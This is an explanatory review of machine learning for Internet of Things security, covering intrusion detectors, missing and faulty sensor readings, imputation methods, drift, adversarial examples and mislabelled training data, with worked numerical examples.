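# AI for Security in the Internet of Things: Noisy Data, Adversarial Examples and Ethics

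## What machine learning does in the Internet of Things

The Internet of Things (IoT) consists of everyday and industrial devices that sense or act on the physical world and exchange data over a network. *Foundational Cybersecurity Activities for IoT Product Manufacturers* (Fagan, Megas and colleagues, 2026) defines an IoT device as one with at least one sensor or actuator (a part that heats, moves, switches or otherwise changes something physical) and at least one network interface, such as Wi-Fi or Bluetooth. Electricity meters, doorbell cameras and factory pumps with remote-controlled valves all meet this definition. *State of Enterprise IoT* (IoT Analytics, 2026) counted 21.1 billion connected devices at the end of 2025.

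Most Internet of Things devices follow simple rules. A thermostat, for example, can use a one-line rule to switch a boiler on at 18 degrees. Machine learning is useful when nobody knows how to write the rule, such as for recognizing from traffic patterns that someone has hijacked a camera, or from a wristband's motion sensor that the wearer has fallen. A learning program fits a function to past data and applies it to new data, so its accuracy is limited by the quality of both.

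Picture a home with a camera over the front door, a thermostat, a glucose monitor on a diabetic resident's arm, and a router through which the other three reach the internet. (The router has no sensor or actuator, so on a strict reading it isn't an IoT device at all. But everyone else's traffic crosses it, which makes it a natural place to look for attacks.)

### From a packet to an action

The camera sends data in packets, small blocks that each carry an address. One packet means little on its own, so the router groups the packets that the camera and one other machine exchange in a single connection and summarises them as a row of numbers, called a flow. A feature is one number that a model takes as input, such as the duration of the flow or the number of bytes sent each way. Some features draw on several flows, such as the number of different addresses the camera contacted in the past minute.

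*A Survey on Intelligent Internet of Things* (Aouedi, Vu and colleagues, 2024) gives the general form of a predictive model as y = f(x; θ), where x stands for the features, θ for the model's parameters and y for the prediction. Training finds θ from past examples, and inference applies the trained function to new inputs.

Here is an invented detector with two features. Let x₁ be the number of addresses the camera contacted in the past minute and x₂ the share of them that replied, and suppose training has produced

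y = σ(0.05x₁ − 4x₂ + 1), with σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

The function σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. A healthy camera contacts two addresses and both reply, so the sum inside the brackets is −2.9 and y is about 0.05. A hijacked camera searching for other devices to attack might contact 120 addresses, of which 5% reply. The sum is then 6.8 and y is 0.999. Deep neural networks chain together many such units and can have millions of parameters, but they also turn a row of features into a score.

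Software decides by comparing the score with a threshold, say 0.5. It might then log the event, message the owner, or cut the camera off from the network. Somebody has to choose the threshold and the response, since training does not set either in this example.

Other data travel further. *Machine Learning Systems for Intelligent Services in the Internet of Things* (Toussaint and Ding, 2020) describes the usual route. Data go from sensors over a local network and the internet to cloud servers, which store the data and train and run the models, and then sometimes back to an actuator. The glucose monitor might work this way. Its sensor produces a small current, which the device converts to a reading. A phone forwards the reading to the manufacturer's servers, where a model estimates whether the wearer's blood sugar is about to drop. If so, the phone sounds an alert.

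*A Holistic Review of Machine Learning Adversarial Attacks in IoT Networks* splits the same route into four layers, with different threats at each. The perception layer holds the sensors and actuators, and an attacker can insert fake data there. The network layer is above it, followed by a middleware layer for storage and processing, and an application layer of dashboards and phone apps. The review favours the middleware as the home for learned security systems because it has the computing power. Hosting these systems also makes the middleware a target for attacks on the models.

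### Detecting, interpreting, controlling

The two-feature example is a simplified intrusion detector, a system that examines network traffic or device behaviour and flags what looks like an attack. Most real detectors have to learn from flows that someone has labelled "normal" or "attack". This is supervised learning, which Aouedi and colleagues call the most used approach in the IoT. Labelling is slow, and networks produce enormous amounts of unlabelled traffic, so interest is growing in semi-supervised learning, which combines a few labelled examples with many unlabelled ones. Unsupervised learning uses no labels and groups similar data together, so that a flow unlike any group stands out.

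A second use of machine learning is to interpret sensor data. Toussaint and Ding's examples include detecting falls, recognising a wearer's physical activity and finding electricity theft. Another is load disaggregation, in which a model uses a household's electricity consumption to work out which appliances were running. The glucose alert is also an example of this use. These models are not security tools in the usual sense, but they depend on data from the same cheap devices, so an attacker who wants to cause a false medical alert can target the sensor data instead of the intrusion detector.

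Then there is control, where the output moves equipment. Engineers often use reinforcement learning for this: a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward or penalty after each, and gradually favours the actions that pay. In Q-learning, a standard version, the program keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of how good action a is in state s, and after each step it updates

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)],

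where r is the reward, s′ the next state, α the learning rate and γ a discount on future reward. The maximum runs over the actions a′ available in the next state. Say the thermostat's estimate for heating a cold, occupied room is 2. It heats, earns a reward of 1, and arrives in a state whose best action has an estimate of 4. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, the new estimate is 2 + 0.1 × (1 + 3.6 − 2) = 2.26.

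If the reward depends on room temperature, it also relies on a sensor. A thermometer that reads three degrees high therefore corrupts both the state and the reward, and the program keeps learning from both errors.

### Why this is harder than in a data centre

A data centre typically has one operator, good hardware and a short replacement cycle. The house has none of these.

IoT Analytics estimates that in December 2025, under 1% of connected devices had an AI accelerator, a chip built for machine-learning arithmetic. Small models can still run without one (the two-feature detector would run on almost any device), but training takes considerably more computation and time than inference, as Toussaint and Ding point out. A thermostat may therefore run a model that it couldn't train itself. Heavy computation goes to the cloud over a wireless link, which adds delay, cost, security risks and privacy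 problems.

The sensors are often cheap and operate in poor conditions. Fagan and colleagues mention strict cost limits, extreme temperatures and high humidity. They also note that buyers frequently expect IoT products to stay in service for decades, though probably few machine-learning models have been in use that long.

Software support may end long before then. Staff at the FTC, the US consumer regulator, looked up 184 connected products for *Smart Device Makers' Failure to Provide Software Updates May Leave You Smarting*, and nearly 89% of the manufacturers' web pages did not disclose how long updates would last. Meanwhile, a detector trained on the home's traffic in its first year receives different traffic in the eighth, after new firmware, new phones and perhaps a second camera. This is an example of drift, a shift over time in a sensor, a network or its users that makes earlier training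 data unrepresentative.

These problems are worse when devices come from different manufacturers. The camera, thermostat and glucose monitor may come from three firms with different data formats and update schedules, and no firm sees data from the whole house. Toussaint and Ding list differences between data sources among the known challenges for smart grids and health devices. A model trained on the behavior of one manufacturer's camera may be of little use with another's.

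### Accident and attack

Data can go wrong at collection, during training or in use, and at each point the cause can be a fault or a person.

Errors can enter data at collection, when a sensor ages or a radio link drops a reading. Noisy data means data that are wrong, missing, extreme or mislabelled, whether or not anyone intended it. The typical accident during training is label noise, as when an analyst marks attack traffic as normal and the detector learns the mistake. In poisoning, an attacker deliberately corrupts the training data or the model itself before anyone uses it. A taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) lists what a poisoner might control, including some of the training data, their labels, the model's parameters or the code of the learning algorithm. In federated learning, devices keep their data and send only model updates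 to a server that combines them, so a hijacked device can send a harmful update.

Once the model is in use, drift can degrade it even without an attacker. An adversarial example is an input that someone alters at this stage to make a trained model give a wrong output. In the hijacked camera example, the attacker could slow the search to 10 addresses a minute and add connections to machines that are sure to answer, so that half of the addresses reply. The sum then falls to 0.5 − 2 + 1 = −0.5, y falls to 0.38, and no alarm sounds, but the search takes much longer.

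Anyone who knew the three numbers in that formula could work out the evasion on paper. That would be a white-box attack, which uses full knowledge of the model. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only observe the model's outputs, or train a substitute and hope that inputs that fool it also fool the target. *A Holistic Review of Machine Learning Adversarial Attacks in IoT Networks* judges white-box attacks generally infeasible in practice but useful for estimating the worst case. A claim that a detector resists attack therefore means little without a threat model, which states what the attacker knows, wants and can change.

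A single bad reading may not reveal its cause. A glucose reading of zero could come from a loose sensor or from tampering, and the model processes it the same way in either case. Averaging ten thermometers works well against independent random errors, because some read high and others low, but an attacker who controls three of them can push all three in the same direction and change tactics after learning about the averaging. NIST's taxonomy reasonably leaves out accidental flaws because it catalogues attacks, but a household has to deal with both.

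### Counting a detector's errors

Robustness is how well a model keeps its performance when data are noisy or deliberately altered, so it needs a measure of performance to start from. Suppose a detector examines 10,000 flows, of which 100 are attacks (the counts are invented):

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Normal | 120 | 9,780 | 9,900 |

The 20 attacks without an alarm are missed detections, and the 120 normal flows with one are false alarms. Four measures summarise the table:

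- Accuracy is the share of all flows that the detector classified correctly: (80 + 9,780)/10,000 = 98.6%.
- Precision is the share of alarms that are right: 80/200 = 40%.
- Recall is the share of attacks that the detector found: 80/100 = 80%.
- The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall: 2 × 0.4 × 0.8/(0.4 + 0.8) = 0.53.

Accuracy is nearly useless here because a detector that never raised an alarm would score 99%, higher than the real one. F1 avoids this problem because it excludes the 9,780 true negatives, and because the harmonic mean stays close to the lower of precision and recall. A detector that flagged every flow would have perfect recall and 1% precision, giving an ordinary average of about 0.5 but an F1 score of 0.02.

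F1 has a weakness too, which matters when reading published results: it depends on how common attacks are in the test data. If the same detector, with the same 80% recall and 1.2% of normal flows wrongly flagged, is tested on 5,000 attacks and 5,000 normal flows, its precision rises to about 98.5% and its F1 to 0.88. On a home network, where attacks are rare, most of its alarms would still be false.

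### Wu's survey of 2020

Yulei Wu's survey *Robust Learning Enabled Intelligence for the Internet-of-Things* (2020) covers both noisy data and adversarial examples in the IoT. Wu wrote it with high-stakes uses in mind, such as self-driving cars and remote surgery, where a model has to cope with bad data regardless of its source.

Wu divides noisy data into incomplete data and outlier data. For incomplete data, some methods fill the gaps with estimates, while others protect privacy, since some gaps exist because people or protocols deliberately withhold information. For outliers, engineers can either remove the bad data or build models that tolerate them. The outlier category is too broad, since it includes wrong labels and datasets with too few examples of one class, neither of which is an outlier in the ordinary sense. Wu's list of causes is more useful and includes radio interference, cheap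 sensors with high error rates, and mismatched timing, as when a model needs a reading every minute but gets one an hour.

The adversarial half covers the reliability of neural networks and then of reinforcement learning. Much of this work doesn't involve an attacker. Wu describes models that give no answer when a prediction looks unreliable, automatic test generators for self-driving software, and reinforcement learning systems whose results vary with the random numbers they start from. One measure is directly relevant to attacks because it finds the largest change in a model's predictions when someone perturbs the input within a fixed range. Wu also uses "adversarial examples" loosely, for both tampered training data and inputs altered at the time of use. NIST uses separate terms for the two, and the defences differ enough to justify the distinction.

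The survey is now dated. It cites a forecast of 38.6 billion IoT devices by 2025, nearly twice what IoT Analytics counted, though firms may define a device differently. Later papers are often narrower. *Robustness Analysis of Machine Learning Models for IoT Intrusion Detection* (2026) is about poisoning attacks on intrusion detectors, and *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness of IoT Intrusion Detection via SHAP-Based Attribution Fingerprinting* (2025) is about the detectors' resistance to adversarial inputs.

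Ethics is the last of Wu's eight open problems and gets one short paragraph, which is about reinforcement learning. Wu asks for algorithms that can learn in the real world without risking lives, and names fairness, accountability, safety and transparency as design principles. Fairness covers data, design, outcomes and implementation, while accountability applies throughout design and implementation. Safety includes accuracy, reliability, security and robustness, and transparency mostly means models that people can interpret. The paragraph would usually not cover an intrusion detector that wrongly cuts off the glucose monitor, because most such detectors learn from labelled examples rather than rewards.

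## Faulty, missing and drifting sensor readings

Most bad data in the Internet of Things come from ordinary faults. Besides radio interference, cheap sensors and mismatched timing, Wu blames malfunctions and poor calibration, and Lai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Impute On-Demand*, add network interruptions and flat batteries. These leave different traces:

| Fault | What it leaves in the data |
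|---|---|
| Radio interference | Scattered gaps, or a burst of them while the interference lasts |
| Lost packets | Missing sensor readings; in network traffic, flows with too few packets or bytes |
| Failed sensor | One value repeated, a constant zero or maximum, or nothing |
| Uncalibrated sensor | Plausible readings that are all too high or too low |
| Flat battery | A gap that lasts until somebody changes the battery |
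| Mismatched sampling rates | Regular gaps: an hourly sensor leaves 59 of every 60 slots empty in a per-minute model |
| Cheap sensor | Random scatter around the true value |

An uncalibrated sensor is probably the hardest fault to detect, because no readings are missing and no single reading looks odd. A repeated value is also ambiguous, since some rooms do stay at 19 degrees all night. Software can also turn an obvious gap into a false measurement by recording a missing reading as zero.

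*Data Quality in Edge Machine Learning* (Belgoumri, Bouadjenek et al., 2024) argues that faults are more frequent and harder to detect when learning happens on or near the devices. The hardware has little computing power to spare for checks, and the data are spread across many places. In federated learning, the server never receives the raw readings, so it can't check them for faults such as a thermometer stuck on one value.

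### Why a reading is missing

Statisticians classify gaps by what determines them. Let x be the full set of readings, x_obs the readings that arrived, and m the pattern of gaps.

- Readings are missing completely at random if P(m | x) = P(m). The chance of a gap has nothing to do with the data, as when a weak Wi-Fi signal loses one packet in twenty.
- They are missing at random if P(m | x) = P(m | x_obs), so that the chance of a gap depends only on data that did arrive. A pump might interfere with a thermometer's radio while a log records when the pump ran.
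- They are missing not at random if the chance of a gap depends on the lost values themselves, even after allowing for everything that arrived.

(The middle name is misleading. Gaps that are "missing at random" can follow a strict pattern, provided the observed data explain it.)

Suppose a factory machine has true temperatures of 50, 55, 58, 62 and 66 degrees over five hours, and its sensor fails above 60. The log contains 50, 55, 58 and two blanks. The observed mean is 54.3, while the true mean is 58.2. If an engineer fills both blanks with the observed mean, the series becomes 50, 55, 58, 54.3, 54.3. The machine then seems to have warmed a little and cooled, and an alarm set at 60 degrees never sounds. The filled series also has a standard deviation of 2.6 instead of the true 5.5, so the machine appears steadier than it is.

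If two of the five readings are instead lost at random, there are ten possible pairs, and the mean of the three remaining readings ranges from 54.3 to 62 depending on which pair is lost. The average of those ten means is exactly 58.2. Random losses can therefore mislead on a given day, but the errors tend to cancel over many days. When heat causes the losses, a year of data gives a precise average that is still too low.

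An engineer can't tell from the log alone which kind of gap it contains, because the readings that would settle it are missing. The engineer has to know that the sensor's range ends at 60, or install a second thermometer. The timing of the blanks still gives a hint, since two blanks straight after three rising readings should cause more worry than two on a cool morning. For this reason, many repair methods also take as input a mask, which is a grid of ones and zeros that marks which readings arrived.

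### Filling the gaps

Filling gaps with estimates is called imputation. The simplest method that uses the order of the readings is to carry the last value forward. In the factory example, this gives estimates of 58 and 58, which are off by 4 and 8 degrees and still below the alarm threshold. The method is reasonable when only a packet or two is missing and the room's temperature changes slowly, but it becomes less accurate as the gap lengthens.

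A neighbouring sensor that still works helps more, because its readings can be used to estimate the missing ones. Regression fits x̂ = a + bz, where z is the neighbour's reading, using the hours in which both sensors worked. If a second sensor on the machine reads 48, 53, 56, 60 and 64, the first three hours give a = 2 and b = 1, and the estimates for the blanks are 62 and 66. Real sensors agree less closely than in this invented example. The fit also uses only temperatures below 60, so applying it above 60 assumes that the relationship continues to hold. The method also requires the neighbour to keep working when the first sensor fails, but a power cut or a failed router can stop readings from many sensors at once. *ImputeGAP*, a software library for testing repairs (Nater and Khayati, 2025), includes such a "blackout" among the gap patterns that users can simulate.

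Low-rank matrix completion extends the idea to many sensors. Put sensors in rows and times in columns, describe each sensor i by a short list of numbers uᵢ and each time j by a list vⱼ of the same length, and choose the lists to minimise

Σ (xᵢⱼ − uᵢ · vⱼ)²,

where the sum covers only the readings that arrived. The product uᵢ · vⱼ then estimates the missing ones. With lists of length one, every sensor's row is a multiple of the same pattern. If one electricity meter shows 10, 20 and 30 units and another shows 15, 30 and a blank, the second runs at 1.5 times the first and the blank becomes 45. This works when a few shared causes, such as weather and working hours, drive most of the readings. It has no way of knowing about a fault that affects one machine only.

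In learned imputation, a neural network learns to reconstruct readings from the ones around them, then fills the real gaps. BRITS, a common baseline, processes each series forwards and backwards in time. CSDI starts from random noise and refines it step by step, guided by the known readings.

Foundation models, the latest variety, are trained once on a large mixture of data and then work on new series without further training. In *TS-ICL*, Le Naour, Nabil and Petralia (2026) trained a model of 27 million parameters on about two million real and synthetic series. A user supplies the readings that arrived, with their times, and the model estimates the values at other times, giving a range of quantiles for each value instead of a single guess. For the factory machine, an engineer could connect the alarm to a high quantile, so that a long gap during a temperature rise triggers a warning even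 if the middle estimate stays below 60.

### How well the repairs work

Lai and colleagues tested 13 methods of filling in missing readings on five datasets. One dataset holds traffic flows from 64 road sensors in San Diego, averaging about 375 per five-minute interval, and they hid 25% of its readings at scattered points. Filling the gaps with the mean gave an average absolute error of 208, which is useless, because traffic varies so much between night and rush hour. The best matrix method reduced the error to 38, BRITS to 21, and the researchers' own network, AdaCTSI, to 16.

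The researchers then switched off whole sensors and gave the older networks zeros in place of the missing readings. With half the sensors off, the TimesNet network's error on the remaining sensors reached 107, while BRITS stayed at 24 and AdaCTSI, which leaves failed sensors out of the calculation, stayed at 17. The way a program represents failed sensors can therefore matter as much as the number that fail.

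A more accurate repair improved forecasts by less than it improved the filled values. Lai and colleagues used the repaired San Diego data to forecast traffic five minutes ahead with LightGBM, a standard decision-tree method, and two hours of history. Filling gaps with zeros gave a forecasting error of 26.1. The error fell to 20.3 with PoGeVon, the strongest competing imputer, and to 19.6 with AdaCTSI. AdaCTSI's filled values were 16% more accurate than PoGeVon's, but the forecasts improved by only 3%. For many devices a decent repair is probably good enough, and the choice may depend on computing requirements. AdaCTSI can run in under 2 megabytes of memory, little enough for a microcontroller, if it processes the sensors in 16 small groups, which slightly reduces its accuracy.

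These gaps were scattered without regard to the values. Liao, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Multivariate Time Series Data Imputation via Distributionally Robust Regularization*, made the more useful comparison. They took ten datasets, including hospital patients, jet engines, gas sensors and air quality, and removed 10%, 50% or 90% of the readings, first at random and then with extreme values more likely to go. Their own method, DRIO, trains a network to cope with data that differ somewhat from those it observed. Averaging the published squared errors over all ten datasets and three missing rates gives the following, in standardised units where constantly guessing the average scores about 1:

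| Method | Random gaps | Value-dependent gaps | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.02 | 1.12 | +10% |
| Matrix factorisation | 1.53 | 1.58 | +3% |
| BRITS | 0.40 | 0.50 | +25% |
| DRIO | 0.34 | 0.43 | +25% |

The learned methods had much lower error in both conditions, but their error rose the most in relative terms when the gaps depended on the values. On these averages, DRIO's error rose by a quarter, as did BRITS's, though DRIO's started lower. Liao and colleagues nevertheless describe DRIO's loss of accuracy as mild compared with its competitors'. On the hospital data, DRIO's error rose by half, from 0.52 to 0.79.

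A quarter is probably an underestimate for the factory sensor. In this experiment, the chance of losing a reading was proportional to Φ(|z|), where z is the reading's distance from the average in standard deviations and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Φ(|z|) is 0.5 for an average reading and never exceeds 1, so the most extreme reading was only about twice as likely to be lost as an average one. But a sensor that cuts out at 60 degrees loses every reading above that, and a network trained without any such readings is unlikely to estimate one.

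Sophisticated methods did not always perform well either. On one set of traffic data, CSDI's error was 14 with random gaps and 50 with value-dependent ones, about forty times worse than filling with the mean. Its results there also varied enormously with the share of data missing.

TS-ICL has had the broadest test, on 33 datasets with 50% or 70% of points missing, or with two or four whole days cut from a four-week window. Its error was 17% lower than that of the next best general-purpose model, and both beat BRITS by a wide margin, even though BRITS had trained on each dataset separately. On six datasets that included related series, using those series cut TS-ICL's error by a further 39%. However, the gaps did not seem to depend on the missing values, so the ranking may not hold for a sensor that fails when it gets hot.

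Engineers usually check a repair method by hiding some known readings at random and seeing how well the method recovers them. Liao and colleagues found that choosing a model's settings this way worked less well as more data went missing, particularly with value-dependent gaps. In the factory, the test could hide only the known readings of 50, 55 and 58, so a method could pass it perfectly without ever estimating a dangerous temperature.

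In *End-to-End Learning for Partially-Observed Time Series with PyPOTS*, a tutorial on a software toolkit, Du, Zhan and colleagues (2026) warn against treating outputs from incomplete series as ground truth. They also object to repairing data in one step and analysing them in another, because errors from the first step carry over unnoticed. They propose training the detector or forecaster directly on the incomplete data instead. When that isn't practical, engineers should at least store the filled values with a mask marking which readings were missing, so that anyone investigating an alarm can tell measurements from estimates.

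### Removing outliers

Wu describes several systems that delete or filter extreme values before a model trains on the data. A common rule is to compute z = (x − mean)/standard deviation and discard any reading with |z| above 3. This is sensible for a room thermometer that occasionally reads 900 degrees.

In security data, a filter that deletes readings with a high z-score can delete attacks. The camera in the two-feature example normally contacts two addresses a minute. Suppose it does so for 99 minutes out of 100 but contacts 120 addresses in the other minute because someone has hijacked it. The mean is 3.2 and the standard deviation is 11.7, so the attack has a z-score of about 10 and the filter deletes it. If this happens before training, the detector learns from a history with no attack in it, and if it happens in live operation, the detector never receives the evidence.

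If the attack lasts for 20 of the 100 minutes, the mean rises to 25.6 and the standard deviation to 47.2. The attack's z falls to 2, so the filter keeps it, and it then counts as part of the camera's ordinary behaviour if nobody labels it. The same rule removes the brief attack, which is data the detector needed.

Deleting nothing is also a poor policy, since a few absurd readings can distort a model. It is better to check separately whether a value is unusual and whether it is wrong, which the filter treats as the same question. Physical limits can identify some errors, such as a reading of 900 degrees in a living room, and a second sensor can settle other cases. Readings that remain in doubt should be logged and flagged. A thermostat can ignore a suspicious reading when deciding whether to heat, while the intrusion detector still receives the original.

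### Drift and retraining

A missing value or an outlier can be visible in a single row of data, but drift shows up only over time. It has two main forms. In the first, the distribution of the features, P(x), changes while their meaning stays the same, as when a household buys more phones and traffic increases. In the second, the meaning changes, so the same features x call for a different correct label y, and P(y | x) changes. For example, a firmware update might make a camera contact 30 update servers, so that a pattern that used to indicate an attack is now normal. The second form usually does more harm, and it is harder to detect because someone has to label new data.

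One standard way to detect a small, persistent shift is the cumulative sum test. Suppose a second thermometer stands next to the thermostat, and let dₜ be the difference between the two on day t. The program computes

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + dₜ − k)

and raises an alarm when S exceeds a limit h. The allowance k absorbs ordinary noise. With k = 0.1 and h = 1, a sensor that starts to read 0.3 degrees high adds 0.2 to the sum each day and triggers the alarm on the sixth. No single difference of 0.3 would have stood out. (A matching sum with the sign reversed catches a sensor that starts to read low.)

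Without the second thermometer, the program could only compare this month's temperatures with last month's, and it would raise the same alarm for a faulty sensor as for the arrival of spring. A drift test can detect a change, but finding the cause requires outside information.

Change over time can also affect imputation models. In Lai and colleagues' test on hourly air pollution in Beijing, models filled gaps using patterns from a different year. SAITS, a well-known neural network, had an average error of 72, worse than the 64 from using the mean, while BRITS had an error of 14 and AdaCTSI 6. The researchers attribute the poor results of several networks to limited transfer between years.

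Retraining on recent data is often the right way to correct drift, but doing it automatically is dangerous. Recent data have no labels unless someone has checked them, so a program that retrains every month typically has to treat last month's data as normal. For example, a rule might raise an alarm when the camera contacts more than twice as many addresses a minute as last month's average. An attacker who starts at two addresses a minute and increases the rate by 50% each month would reach about 115 after ten months, close to the hijacked camera's 120, without ever triggering the alarm. This is a slow form of poisoning, but a sensor that gradually loses its calibration would shift the model in the same way without any attacker.

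The operator can take a few simple precautions. One is to test each new model on an old, trusted set of examples that includes known attacks, and reject the model if it misses them. The operator can also keep the previous model in case it has to be restored, and have a person check a small sample of the new data before training. These precautions are not foolproof, because the test set also goes out of date. For household devices, someone at the manufacturer would have to do this work.

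### Clean benchmarks and field data

Wu writes that in most IoT datasets more than 10% of the data have missing values, or the datasets contain outliers. The claim is imprecise because Wu does not say whether the 10% also applies to outliers or name the datasets covered. Wu takes the claim from a paper by Rahul and Banyal about a data-cleaning method.

By contrast, *Robustness Analysis of Machine Learning Models for IoT Intrusion Detection* reports no missing values or outliers in three standard security datasets, across more than four million rows. The researchers checked the datasets before running poisoning experiments on them. Two of them, CICIoT2023 and Edge-IIoTset, cover consumer and industrial devices, and the third, N-BaIoT, contains traffic from devices infected with two well-known botnets.

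Both statements could be true, because they concern different kinds of data. A temperature log has a blank where a reading failed to arrive. A row in a security dataset is a summary that software calculates from recorded packets. If some packets are missing, the software still produces a number, but it is too small, and a search for blanks won't find the error. Publishers may also remove incomplete rows before releasing a dataset.

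The absence of outliers is harder to believe. Floods of attack traffic differ enormously from a camera's usual light traffic, so the three-standard-deviation rule should flag many extreme values. The paper's description of its data check doesn't include the rule it used. The CICIoT2023 file has 1,048,575 rows, exactly the number that fits in an Excel sheet below a header, so it may be a truncated copy. The N-BaIoT file has about a million of the dataset's seven million or more rows. The finding therefore applies to the files the researchers used, which may be cleaner than the full datasets.

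Detectors can do very well on these files. A gradient boosting model, which combines many small decision trees, reached an F1 score of 99.91% on N-BaIoT. On CICIoT2023, a random forest, another tree-based method, had 99.29% accuracy but an F1 score of only 74.24%. Both results are for rows with no missing features, so even complete data don't guarantee good detection.

Suppose a detector finds 99.9% of attacks in complete rows, and the software around it discards any row with a gap. If 10% of attack flows have a gap, recall drops to 89.9% although the model itself is unchanged. The losses may also be worse during an attack than at other times, since a flood of traffic can saturate the same link that carries the measurements. If 30% of attack flows then have gaps, recall is 69.9%. That would be data missing not at random in a security system, with the attack erasing part of its own evidence.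 (The percentages are invented, but the mechanism is a plausible one.)

Researchers could measure this without much trouble by taking a clean security dataset, removing values in realistic patterns, shifting some features to imitate drift, and plotting recall and false alarms against the severity of the damage. Nater and Khayati's software already simulates gaps covering from 1% to 80% of a series. But the imputation experiments described above used traffic, weather, medical and industrial data, and the security datasets had no gaps to fill. Until someone runs such tests on security data, a score of 99% on a clean file is best read as an upper limit on the detector's score in a house with weak Wi-Fi and an eight-year-old camera.

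## Wrong labels in the data that detectors learn from

A person or a program has to label each flow "normal" or "attack" before training, and a wrong label can mislead a detector even when every measurement is correct. Labelling traffic is harder than labelling photographs of cats, because nothing in a packet shows whether its sender meant harm. In *Network Intrusion Datasets*, a review of 89 public collections, Goldschmidt and Chudá (2025) point out that even experts may struggle to classify a flow, and that attack detectors can give conflicting results for it. The same behaviour can also be normal on one network and suspicious on another.

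### How a flow gets its label

Most public datasets come from laboratories, where researchers launch the attacks themselves and know roughly when each one ran. A script can then label everything the attacking machine sent in that time window as an attack. Suppose an attack runs from 14:00 to 14:30, but the recording machine's clock is two minutes slow, so the recorded times run from 13:58 to 14:28. The script will label the first two minutes of the attack as normal, and anything harmless that the machine sent in the two minutes afterwards as an attack.

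Other scripts assign labels without using time. In *Revisiting Network Traffic Analysis*, Vitorino, Pinto and colleagues (2025) rebuilt three well-known IoT datasets from the original packet recordings and had to label each one differently. Bot-IoT came with files listing the true attacks. For IoT-23, they looked for combinations of address, port and protocol already identified as malicious. For CICIoT23, they labelled every flow with the class given in the name of its recording.

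Labelling a whole recording is the crudest of these methods. Goldschmidt and Chudá note that an infected device keeps sending legitimate traffic, such as the messages that devices on a local network use to find each other, and that this traffic gets the attack label too. A rule based on addresses also mislabels legitimate traffic unless it is limited by port or protocol, and it misses any attacking machine that isn't on the list.

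On a working network there is no attack schedule to consult. Somebody has to investigate, and George, Nodet and colleagues (2024), in *Mislabeled examples detection viewed as probing machine learning models*, describe cyber security as a field where labelling takes scarce experts and slow forensic work. A popular shortcut is for the experts to write labelling rules that a program applies to everything. One such rule might be "more than 20 addresses in a minute is an attack". This would mislabel a camera that contacts 30 update servers after a firmware change, and also a hijacked camera that slows its search to 10 addresses. A detector trained on these labels may simply learn the rule, including its mistakes. (An attacker can also flip labels on purpose, which is a form of poisoning.)

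### What the public datasets contain

Vitorino and colleagues mention earlier reviews that found incomplete flows and inconsistent labels in public datasets. Their own experiment revealed a more basic problem: the number of flows depends heavily on the program that assembles them. The two columns below come from the same recordings, or nearly the same in the case of Bot-IoT:

| Dataset and class | Flows as published | Flows after re-extraction |
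|---|---|---|
| Bot-IoT, normal | 7,441 | 1,601,930 |
| IoT-23, normal | 518,458 | 68,365 |
| IoT-23, Mirai botnet | 20,263,372 | 3,434,426 |
| CICIoT23, normal | 1,098,191 | 595,785 |

Each label applies to a whole flow, so a program that draws flow boundaries differently changes which packets each label covers, although these differences aren't label errors in themselves. A long flow gets one label even if it contains both ordinary packets and an attack.

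The strangest change is in the Bot-IoT row, where normal flows increased 215-fold even though the new program summarised traffic over 60 seconds instead of 5, which might be expected to produce fewer flows. Vitorino's team attributes the larger overall total to a more thorough analysis of the connections. Some attack flows may also have failed to match the list of true attacks and been labelled normal by default, but the counts alone can't show whether this happened.

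Some traffic is labelled as an attack because it was intended as one, even though it would not have had the intended effect. Denial-of-service attacks, for example, try to overwhelm a machine with traffic. Goldschmidt and Chudá cite Catillo and colleagues, who found that many of the examples in public datasets were too inefficient to do this or relied on unrealistic settings. A detector trained on them learns to recognise attacks that would not have worked.

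### Why rare attacks suffer most

When attacks are rare, even a small rate of labeling errors can make most of the attack labels wrong. If a script mislabels 5% of each class in a set of 10,000 flows, 100 of which are attacks, it marks 5 attacks as normal and 495 normal flows as attacks. Of the 590 flows labeled as attacks, 495 (84%) are actually normal, while only 5 of the 9,410 flows labeled normal are attacks. If half the flows had been attacks, the same script would have got only 5% of its attack labels wrong.

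A large dataset can reduce the harm from wrong labels. The 495 mislabelled flows resemble the 9,405 normal flows that the script labelled correctly, so a model with enough examples may learn to disregard the wrong labels. Zhao, Di Monda and colleagues (2026), in *Network Intrusion Detection Adaptability under Spurious Labels*, accept this for large datasets but not for a new attack with only a handful of labelled flows, because each error then badly distorts the class.

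Wrong labels also make test scores unreliable. A perfect detector would flag exactly the 100 real attacks. Under the script's labels, 95 of those flags would count as correct and 5 as false alarms, and the detector would appear to miss 495 attacks. Its recall would be 16% and its F1 score 0.28. A worse detector that had learned the script's errors could easily score higher. Correcting a benchmark's labels can therefore raise or lower published scores.

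### Building the errors into the loss

If an engineer knows how often each class gets each label, training can allow for it. The noise transition matrix T holds these rates, with entries Tᵢⱼ = P(observed label j | true label i). (George and colleagues write it with the indices the other way round.) For the script above it is:

| | Labelled normal | Labelled attack |
|---|---|---|
| Truly normal | 0.95 | 0.05 |
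| Truly attack | 0.05 | 0.95 |

An ordinary classifier produces a probability pᵢ for each class, and training minimises the loss −log p_y, where y is the label in the data. The corrected version first converts the probabilities of the true classes into probabilities of the labels,

qⱼ = Σᵢ pᵢTᵢⱼ,

and then minimises −log q_y.

Suppose the model gives a flow a 1% chance of being an attack, and the flow is labelled "attack". The ordinary loss is −log 0.01 = 4.6. With the correction, the probability of an attack label is 0.99 × 0.05 + 0.01 × 0.95 = 0.059, and the loss is 2.8. The slope of the loss, which determines how strongly training pushes the model to raise its 1%, falls by about 85% because a labelling error is now a plausible explanation. Over many similar flows that are all truly normal, ordinary training would settle on an attack probability of 5%, matching the labels, while corrected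 training would settle on zero. The difference matters mostly to an operator who sets a low alarm threshold to catch rare attacks.

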